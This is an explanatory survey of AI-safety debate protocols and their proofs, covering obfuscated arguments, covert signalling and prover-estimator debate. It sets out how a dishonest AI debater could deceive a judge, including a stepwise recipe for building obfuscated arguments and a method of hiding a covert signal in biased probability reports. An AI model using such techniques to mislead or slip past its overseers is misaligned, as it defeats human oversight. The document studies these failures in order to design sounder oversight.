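For example, if the copies pick 0.62 and 0.81, their sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43 after dropping the whole part. The transcript therefore records a flaw, and Alice leaves the study out. As long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, the result is also random, and a dishonest debater cannot control it. A developer can make the copies independent by running each one in a context that omits the other's number.

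This joint coin flip deals with the problem of the 300 heads, for which Irving and colleagues knew of no natural debate. Alice now controls only the stated probability, which Bob can challenge.

If Bob makes no challenge, the judge accepts the last entry in the transcript without asking anyone. If he challenges the 75%, the judge asks many people that question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

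The guarantee covers questions where the computation, using real human judgements, would give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. If the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is "no", an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to 2/5. A majority vote over roughly 130 debates would raise the honest side's chance to about 99%.

The protocol also assumes that the result is stable under small changes in the judges' probabilities of saying "yes". A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing these probabilities by at most δ on every question changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × δ. Every computation meets this condition for some K of about T, the number of steps. But the number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

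A contract that needs approval for all 1,000 of its clauses is unstable. If the chance of approval drops from 100% to 99.9% for each clause, the chance that all of them pass falls to 37%. K is about 1,000, so it would take less work to ask about every clause. A majority vote over 1,001 judgements, each with a 75% chance of "yes", is much more stable. Every probability would have to fall by about 25 percentage points before the result was in doubt, and a K of 3.5 is enough.

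But the constants in the proof are enormous. Even with K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million ratings to settle one challenge. With the majority vote, it needs about 240 million ratings to check a computation that uses only 1,001 judgements. One reason is that the protocol has to detect very small errors. With K = 1, Alice loses if her stated probability differs from the raters' share by a sixth of a percentage point. An opinion poll would need about 260,000 respondents for a margin of error that small. A tighter analysis might reduce the number of ratings, which doesn't grow with the length of the transcript. But as the proof stands, the protocol saves human work only on computations that need many millions of judgements.

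*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the protocol is correct. The Lean version has different constants and takes its random numbers from an outside source, which eliminates the copies of Alice and Bob.

The only human error this version handles is random disagreement. If most people would misjudge a study, an accurate prediction of their judgement is misleading, and Bob can beat Alice even if she writes the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people give wrong answers to some of the questions. They also ask whether the debaters need predictions of human judgement as accurate as the theorem assumes.

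### How few bits the judge has to read

Condon and colleagues describe probabilistically checkable debate systems, in which the judge needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate for any problem in PSPACE. They compare this judge to a voter too busy to catch more than a few sound bites of a candidates' debate.

The construction starts with an ordinary debate in which Alice and Bob encode every statement. In an extra round at the end, Alice writes a PCP-style proof that the original judge would have ruled for her, or that Bob encoded one of his statements badly. The new judge flips O(log n) coins, where n is the input length, and uses them to choose which bits to read.

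If Alice's claim is true, she can always make the judge accept it. If it is false, Bob can keep the judge's chance of accepting it to at most one half, and further checks reduce that chance.

The original debates were long, partly because each player had to restate all earlier moves on every turn. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* replaces this repetition with codes that protect two-way conversations from noise. The length of the new debates is nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that computes the original judge's decision. The method needs that circuit, which nobody can write down for a human judge.

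*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), studies how little a judge needs to read if it uses no randomness. It defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the input and transcript combined that the judge can read and still decide correctly.

In their method, Alice again writes everything out. Suppose a circuit with eight million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 23-bit pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, a total of 26 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates.

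The same method can shorten any debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done, and Bob points to one gate in it. The judge therefore needs to read only on the order of log n bits for any problem in PSPACE, even if it also gets polynomially many bits of advice that depend only on the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading so few bits are exactly those that debates with such advice can decide.

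The judge cannot use many fewer queries if every bit of the input could matter. With k queries, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, there are fewer than 2ᵏ bits the judge might read, so it needs about 20 queries to cover a million-bit input. The estimate of 20 bits by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is therefore a minimum. If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, where n is the million bits of input, their method reads 43 bits.

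Nobody is likely to prove soon that some problem in NP needs many more queries than the minimum. Even a proof that such a problem needs log n + 6 queries would imply that any circuit solving it has at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

Randomness helps very little. A judge that may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 queries, or about 17 for a million bits. Suppose two inputs differ in one bit and have opposite answers. If one debater always argues as if the first input were real, and the other as if the second were, the transcript is the same whichever input is real. The judge can tell the inputs apart only by reading the bit that differs, and with too few queries it will usually miss that bit. This doesn't contradict the result of Condon and colleagues, because their judge can read the whole input without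 using any queries.

The logarithmic bound assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effects of limited debaters and human judgements as open problems. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. In the caffeine review, the pointer to a disputed study might take ten bits, but a person may have to read several pages to judge whether Bob is right.

### Correct verdicts from slanted transcripts

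An honest Bob can ensure that the verdict is correct, but this doesn't give him control over what else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is and choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause of the damage, so Bob may have no false statement to dispute.

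Holland and colleagues distinguish an agent's task objective, here winning the debate, from a latent objective, which is some other effect it wants. They define task-admissible latent optimisation as pursuing a latent objective while still doing well enough at the task. The latent objective they study is hidden-hypothesis disclosure, which measures how many bits of information about a hidden fact the judge's view of the debate gives beyond what the question reveals.

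The paper applies these definitions to the debate with uncertain judgements. Alice wants to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact, so she raises every stated probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. Bob is honest, but he has to allow for errors in his own estimates, so he lets small deviations pass.

If Δ is small enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives "yes". With K = 1, this covers biases up to 1/2400. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit set by how uncertain the hidden fact was. This result assumes that none of the true probabilities is close to 0 or 1.

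The bias is like that of a slightly unfair coin, which looks normal over a few tosses but not over millions. When Δ = 1/2400, Δ²T reaches 1 after nearly six million rounds. No person would notice this bias, though a program that read the transcript might. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that debates can carry covert signals than it is that Alice can sway a human judge. The bridge example is closer to ordinary persuasion, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

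A challenge can reveal the fact immediately, because the last digits of the disputed probability may show whether Alice added or subtracted Δ. Holland and colleagues suggest limiting the precision of reports, shortening debates or restricting access to transcripts, but each needs its own analysis.

The remedy that Holland and colleagues do analyse lets Bob challenge a steady drift over the last W rounds. The judge checks all of those rounds and adds up the deviations. If Alice uses a constant bias of at least 1/(d√W), where d is about 150 times K, she wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. But to catch a bias of 1/2400 with K = 1, the judge would have to check 256 rounds, using about 11 billion ratings. Alice could also change the direction of the bias between rounds so that the deviations cancel. The researchers say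 that their guarantee covers only constant bias and doesn't make transcripts confidential.

### Computations too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out the whole computation in steps that people can judge. She could do this for the primes up to 64, but not for the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ if she had to list every number. Li and colleagues likewise say that doubly-efficient debate covers a more limited class of problems than the one they study.

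An AI system may also solve a problem quickly by using patterns from its training data that nobody can check directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the reply that human judgement is also a computation, so people should be able to check a version of the AI's work that is only polynomially longer. Even if this is true, the longer version may be impractical. If the AI needs a million steps and the checkable version needs the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps and Bob has to check them.

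Recursive debate is meant to avoid this by expanding only the steps that Bob disputes. It uses a second oracle to represent what the AI systems know but people don't. Bob then has to know which step to dispute, even when he cannot check them all.

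## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Bob can know that Alice's answer is wrong without knowing which step of her argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they tested debate on people. They call an argument obfuscated if it is false as a whole but neither debater can find the flawed step. Questioning saved copies of Alice does not help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either and her answers need not contradict each other.

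### Physics debates between people

These debates were part of the same project as cross-examination, and the researchers hired the judges online. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions in a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the harder debate problems were beyond the judge.

By the end of the project, debates had a structured format:

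1. Both debaters answer the question. Each backs their answer with subquestions and answers to those.
2. Each may object to the other's answers and propose better ones.
3. A debater can pay a small part of their score to choose the subquestion for the next round. If both offer to pay, chance decides between them. If neither does, the debate ends.
4. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can pay several times on the way down to it and recover those payments by winning. If the opponent's argument is sound, the debater attacking it keeps paying and never finds a mistake.

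Debaters could also state probabilities, including probabilities conditional on earlier claims. If Alice makes two claims, Bob could say that the first is 50% likely to be true and that, if it is, the second must be false. This describes his difficulty exactly but doesn't help him choose which claim to attack.

Barnes and Christiano found that, for every physics question they were studying, they could construct an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer. They published three of these arguments, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, as trees. Each node holds a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every node. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

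Honest arguments were long and fragile too. One honest tree had about 30 nodes when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement about any of its leaves was between near certainty and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. Small doubts also add up, so an opponent who grants each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance of being right can still give the whole argument only a 29% chance.

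They give a recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if the judge assumes it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
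4. Repeat this for whichever part comes up next.

If Bob attacks the implication, the debate continues on the assumption that the subclaim is true. After many rounds, Alice is therefore either defending something true or relying on enough false assumptions to make a false claim easy to defend.

### A number with hidden factors

RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes that are very hard to find. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Bob correctly says that it does. He cites a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

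Alice says that the number has no prime factors. She picks a cutoff X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that Bob has no idea which claim to doubt. He knows that at least one is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number the same way. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose again, and he will almost certainly end up at a small range that contains no factor.

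Alice can also copy Bob's complaint and say that his proof contains an error she can't find. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is right, but so is almost every step in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that finding an error in his proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find an error would then be evidence for his proof, while his failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence for her argument. The problem arises when Bob can't make such a case, either because he doesn't know how hard the flaw would be to find or because he can't explain how he knows.

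### One false leaf in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also show with formal logic how to hide an error at any depth. Let F be a false claim, such as "the tub overflows". Let A be a claim that both debaters consider 50% likely, such as "the number of primes up to 2³⁰⁰ is even".

Alice splits F into two parts, "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, "if A, then F" is true exactly when A is false. Exactly one of the two parts is therefore false, and Bob can't tell which.

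Alice can split either part again. To split a part P, she picks a new claim B, also 50% likely, and replaces P with two statements that together imply it: "if B, then P" and "if (if B, then P), then P".

| P | B | "If B, then P" | "If (if B, then P), then P" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true claim always splits into two true parts, and a false claim into one true part and one false part. If Alice starts with a false claim, exactly one leaf is false however many times she repeats the split. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and as far as anyone knows, each is equally likely to be the false one. The judge has about a 0.1% chance of finding it with one random check, and needs 922 checks without repeats for a 90% chance. After 30 levels, there are more than a billion leaves.

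Bob considers any given leaf 99.9% likely to be true, so he and Alice barely disagree about it, although they disagree completely about F.

The construction only shows how to hide an error. A judge could not evaluate its leaves because their truth depends on claims like A that nobody can settle. The argument about RSA-2048 does not have this problem because the judge can check a narrow range by division.

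### Back to random sampling

The theorem that debate covers PSPACE assumes that Bob chooses the false half every time. With an obfuscated argument he has to guess, so he reaches the false leaf in about one debate in 1,024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, likewise states that the opponent can do no better than random guessing. The judge could get the same odds without Bob by checking one leaf at random.

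No simple rule for the judge solves this. If Bob loses whenever he can't name the flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If he wins by insisting that a flaw exists somewhere, a lying Bob can defeat any long honest argument. The judge could declare a draw, but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force one. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried the researchers as much as lost debates, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

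Li and colleagues proved that better rules can't remove the need for many human judgements if human judgement is a black box. Their result covers a ten-level tree in which every claim needs both of its two parts to be true and every leaf is a different question. Any protocol that is right at least 90% of the time on this tree needs at least 820 human judgements, even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see the whole tree. The count includes judgements that Bob obtains for himself, so it doesn't contradict the result that a judge needs only one human judgement when Bob can check a full transcript.

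Amplification can fail in the same way without anyone lying. In the comments on their post, the researchers describe the counterpart of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose a person splits the question about RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and asks the model whether each contains a prime factor. At most two do, so a model that always answers "no" is right at least 99.8% of the time, but the person who combines its answers wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The researchers add that one can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding all of it.

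Recursive reward modeling would have the same weakness if the helpers received questions they couldn't answer. The agent being evaluated could even gain by producing work that raises such questions.

### Why efficient debaters stop at MA

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could check exponentially large arguments by exploring small parts of them. They concluded instead that if the debaters are efficient, the judge can check only claims in MA.

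Suppose that debate works with efficient debaters. If a claim is true, an honest Alice can win in polynomial time, perhaps with the help of a short witness such as the factors of a number. If the claim is false, an honest Bob has an efficient strategy that beats every Alice. A verifier could then ask for the witness, run both honest strategies itself and accept if Alice won. If the claim were false, Bob's strategy would win whatever the witness was. The witness is therefore a short proof that a fast verifier can check, which puts the claim in MA.

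Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use part of this argument in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* They turn a debate into a protocol with one prover by letting the verifier run the opponent, and prove that debate can't, in general, keep the prover's data secret. They also note that a second prover still allows much shorter verification. Debate with efficient debaters can therefore save the judge a lot of work, but it doesn't extend the class of claims the judge can trust.

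One commenter suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's argument. The researchers replied that this works and is close to how they expected to run debates in practice. But efficient debaters can write only arguments of polynomial length, and a written argument that a fast verifier can check is again a proof of the kind that defines MA. If the developer had enough computing power to check every step, they could also skip the debate and have both arguments read in full by a model trained to imitate a person.

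A judge who doesn't know where to look for a flaw can trust only two sorts of argument: those short enough to check thoroughly, and those that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert relies on concepts that shorten the reasoning, and often trusts them because of experience rather than proof.

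For knowledge of this kind, they turned to imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a written set of lessons that fits the training data and that people, with AI help, find plausible. Debaters could then appeal to the lessons without going through the data again. Barnes told Filan that they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work.

### Two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this failure with the usual oracle for human judgement, H, and a second oracle, D, that represents what the AI systems have learned. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. People can check an answer from D, but only through a longer computation that uses H.

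Suppose that Alice solves a problem in t steps, each of which may consult D, and that people need t steps to check one of D's answers. A transcript that people can judge throughout then has about t² steps. Recursive debate promises to avoid most of them:

1. Alice writes out her t steps.
2. Bob names one of D's answers that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the t steps that justify this answer to a person.
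4. Bob names one of those steps, and the judge checks it.

If t is 1,000, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With three layers of this kind, she writes 3,000 instead of a billion.

But Alice can write "yes" or "no" where D's answer is "I don't know". In the worst case, one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob then has to expand all of them, which again takes a million steps.

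### Challenging Alice with a related question

The same post explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He makes up a related question whose answer he secretly knows and poses it to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy gets it wrong, Bob can continue the debate on that question, where he knows how to win. If the copy gets it right, he must dispute a step in the original transcript.

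This could work for factoring. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks the copy about factors of the result. If the copy claims there are none, he produces the primes.

For this to work in general, Bob must be able to create questions with planted solutions, which the post calls trapdoors, and Alice must be unable to tell them from questions that arise in real debates. Neither is guaranteed. One counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function h, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

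- Given x, find a w for which h(x, w) equals a fixed value, such as all zeros. Bob can't plant a solution, because finding even one suitable pair of x and w is too hard.
- Given x and y, find a w for which h(x, w) = y. Bob can pick x and w at random, compute the hash and present the result as y.

The second problem is easier to plant because Bob can choose the target. The post also considers requiring each problem to come up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then take any proposed solution and ask whichever version of the problem it solves. But the opposite of an easy problem may be intractable. For example, finding a short route between two points in a network is easy, but finding a long one that never visits the same point twice is NP-hard. The rule would therefore require Alice to solve problems that nobody should expect an efficient debater to solve.

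One commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". This would prove little, because Alice might know the factors of the original number but not the factors of Bob's number. According to the reply, Bob would indeed need some argument that the two questions are about equally hard, and the researchers did not know how to make that argument precise. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of naming a false one.

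### How common the problem might be

The evidence from people is limited. Barnes told Filan that her group had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can construct such arguments. The group had constructed arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could become good at it, but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation emerged naturally in this work, and suggest that debates may tend towards it in some settings. The work is weak support for that suggestion, because it covered a few physics problems and the researchers constructed the arguments themselves.

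Obfuscated arguments might also be recognizable. They tend to be long and to depend on every step being right, though many honest arguments do too. They also differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest debater who reached an answer by intuition may also have to construct a different argument for the judge.

A commenter suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that Bob could justify his suspicion. Barnes said that in mechanics she might distrust an argument about forces because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Even in mechanics, her suspicion rests on having solved many problems, which she can't go through in a debate.

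Another objection, raised in a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that obfuscation may need special conditions. Alice has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with factors but may be hard elsewhere. A reply suggested that weak forms of obfuscation are common. When asked for the best of something, Alice can often give the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work might improve on it. In most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more computing power, and a developer could test whether the verdict depends on which debater has more. Factoring is a harder case because there is little partial progress to make before finding a complete factor.

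Fragile arguments can also come from ordinary evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the papers on a subject are sound and support it. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers meet both conditions, Bob has to check all 50, because a mistake about any one of them would reverse the result.

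## Debate over probabilities instead of flaws

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to say which step is wrong. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, he only has to estimate how likely each step is to be correct. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

People often know that something is wrong without knowing where. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a program that puts all its logic into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are. A reviewer who can't name a specific bug can still express doubt by giving a low probability to claims that the code is correct.

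### The rules

1. Alice answers a question "yes" or "no". Bob, the estimator, states the probability that "yes" is right.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim. The probability that Bob's figures imply for it becomes the new estimate in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2.
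5. Once the disputed claim is simple enough, Alice says which way Bob's estimate is off, and a person judges the claim.

Alice earns points at each stage, and Bob loses whatever she earns. The stakes grow by a factor ρ from one stage to the next, where ρ measures how stable Alice's argument has to be. With ρ = 4 and a single split, they are:

| Stage | What Alice earns | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
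| Opening | 1 if a random draw using Bob's estimate matches her answer, otherwise 0 | 1/16 |
| Split | The result of a random draw from Bob's figures for the subclaims, minus his estimate for the main claim | 1/4 |
| Human judgement | The person's verdict, minus Bob's estimate | 1 |

Results and verdicts count as 1 for true and 0 for false. The last two rows apply if Alice said "too low". If she said "too high", the sign reverses, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. At the split, both numbers come from Bob, so Alice earns points by predicting how his estimate for a claim will conflict with his estimates for its parts.

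The person may need evidence, such as an entry in a long proof, to judge the last claim. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies it.

### Twenty ranges and one hidden factor

Suppose Alice again claims that the product of two large, unknown primes is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the product's square root into 20 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one range contains a factor, and as far as either debater knows, it could be any of them.

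Bob has run a primality test, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of 0%. The opening draw comes out as "no", and Alice earns nothing. When she presents her 20 subclaims, Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 95% chance of being true, but the chance that all 20 are true is 0%. This matches his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing here either.

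This is why Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he treated the subclaims as independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Alice could then say that his estimate of 0% was too low and earn about 0.09 points on average.

Alice now picks a range for someone to check. If she says 95% is too low, she earns 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, which averages to zero. She also averages zero if she says "too high". In the older form of debate, she would have won 19 times out of 20 because Bob would have had to guess the range.

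Bob needs to know as much about the factor as Alice does, though he doesn't need to know where it is. If she secretly knew where it was, she could pick the range containing it, say "too high" and earn 0.95 by exposing the flaw in her own argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable, fairly small Bob exists for any strategy Alice might use. His probabilities can be inaccurate as long as no simple test that uses Alice's abilities can tell them apart from the truth. The proof starts with uniform probabilities and, whenever such a test tells them apart from the truth, adjusts them to pass it. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. Each adjustment uses the correct answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a hard problem, and training would have to find Bob some other way.

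### Twelve studies of a drug

Bob could also use low probabilities to attack a true claim. Suppose Alice correctly says that most of 12 studies show a drug works, and she knows which eight do. If Bob is honest, she earns 1/16 at the opening and nothing afterwards.

If Bob instead says that the claim has a 0% chance of being true, he saves that 1/16. Alice says "too low" and lists the studies. Bob now has two main options:

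- He can give the correct answer for every study. A majority then supports the drug, which contradicts his 0%, and Alice earns 1/4.
- He can stay consistent by saying that two of the eight good studies, chosen at random, are flawed. This leaves six out of 12, which is not a majority. But each good study now has only a 75% chance of being sound. Alice picks one and says "too low", a person confirms that it is sound, and she earns 1/4.

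Either way, Bob loses 3/16 more by lying than by being honest. To deny the main claim, he has to be noticeably wrong about at least one study.

An argument is ρ-stable at a given split if, however the errors are correlated, the chance of getting the main claim wrong is at most ρ times the largest chance of getting any one subclaim wrong. For the 12 studies, ρ is 4, because a 25% chance of error on each of the eight good studies can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same figure for any large collection of studies in which two-thirds support the drug.

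The contract that needs approval for all 1,000 clauses is much less stable. Bob can say that exactly one clause is bad and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This lets him deny a true claim while being wrong by only 0.1 percentage points about each clause. With ρ set to 4, Alice earns 0.001 instead of 1/16 for defending a good contract. Setting ρ to 1,000 would allow her argument but reduce her reward for honesty to one millionth of a point.

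The protocol therefore rejects true claims if Alice has only unstable arguments for them, even if both debaters know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should teach her to prefer it.

The first version of the paper defined stability by changes in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. This led to an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and corrected by using overall probabilities instead. The two definitions can give very different results. Bob's story about the contract changes the overall probability of each clause by only 0.1 percentage points, but it makes the last clause certain to be bad once the first 999 have turned out to be good.

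### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check by consulting human judgement. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim.

- Completeness: if Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that comes up, and her argument is ρ-stable throughout, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. This holds against every Bob, even one with unlimited computing power.
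- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size keeps her average earnings to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

Stability therefore affects how useful the protocol is, but not whether Bob can stop Alice from profiting by lying. A developer could also use Alice's average score to tell whether training had worked.

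Unlike completeness, soundness holds only on average over a set of questions. Alice may win some debates while lying, and the judge doesn't learn which answers are wrong. A second theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. With ρ = 4 and one split, Alice must answer more than 95% of questions correctly at any sufficiently exact equilibrium. This holds if at most one question in 1,600 has an unstable argument and at most one in 1,600 has parts she can't answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this order of play by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

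The bound on Bob's size is less reassuring, because it includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ for a claim with q subclaims. Bob has to assign a probability to each of 2ᑫ combinations. The factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 800 billion for 12. Bob's size also grows with 1/η², and the margin η has to be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ to be useful. In a deep debate, the bound is therefore better than checking the whole tree only if ρ² is less than q. In the example with 12 studies, ρ² is 16, so the bound is no better.

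### Letting chance choose the subclaim

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues handle the same kind of stable argument without probability estimates. Their protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can change its output.

A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the subclaims so that every sensitive set weighs at least 1. In the drug example, reversing any two of the eight good studies changes the conclusion, so each study gets a weight of 1/2 and the total is 4. In the contract, every clause is a sensitive set by itself, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest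 ρ for which the argument is stable.

The weights tell Bob where to look:

1. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is more than ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues there.
4. A person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

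If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive set. Their total weight is at least 1, and the total weight of all her answers is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. For example, if Alice claims that eight studies are sound but only six are, Bob picks a false answer a quarter of the time.

After d splits, the chance that a debate catches a false claim by Alice is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three splits into 12 subclaims each and ρ = 4, this bound is 1/64. If Alice has to win every debate, 293 debates catch a false claim at least 99% of the time, compared with 1,728 leaves in the full tree. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins all 293 debates.

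This improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, so he no longer has to be trained to match her. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they didn't test it.

They also prove that the protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on any argument of this kind, including the easier ones. If every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf is a different question, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements. For three splits with ρ = 4, any such protocol needs at least 52 judgements to be right 90% of the time, and the new protocol needs 147.

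To do better, researchers would have to learn something about how human judgement works, or find a use for Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to human judgement.

Both protocols lie between random checking and ordinary debate. They set two sides against each other, and they are interactive because Alice produces only the part of the tree under dispute. But as in a PCP, their guarantees require a false conclusion to come with enough false subclaims in the tree for a random choice to find one. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob's part is so mechanical that a judge who could do the calculation wouldn't need him.

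A PCP creates this spread by encoding the proof, whereas Alice has to find an argument that already has it. In a related comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that rewriting a problem as polynomials would supply plenty of independent evidence, and thus stability. But he added that the theorem rules this out by requiring Alice to know the answers to all the resulting questions.

### Objections

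Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. The difficulty had always been accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving agreed that the practical question remained open and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people.

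She also objected that stability rules out proofs and other arguments that need every step to be right. She was commenting on the first version, which didn't let errors grow from one level to the next. The revised version lets them grow, but the gain is small. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, and the protocol takes no less work than checking every leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

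It is unknown how many other claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible through majority votes, much as von Neumann used them to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They proved this for the original definition of stability. But someone still has to decide whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know how well people can do that. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

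Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and abilities, so it offers no protection if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob.

A third commenter worried about judges with a consistent bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable. Alice could choose subclaims on which the judge's answers contradict each other, then penalise Bob for either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. Biased judges could give wrong answers even if they evaluated the whole tree, so a protocol that only speeds up that evaluation may not help. He was particularly concerned about safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new ideas.

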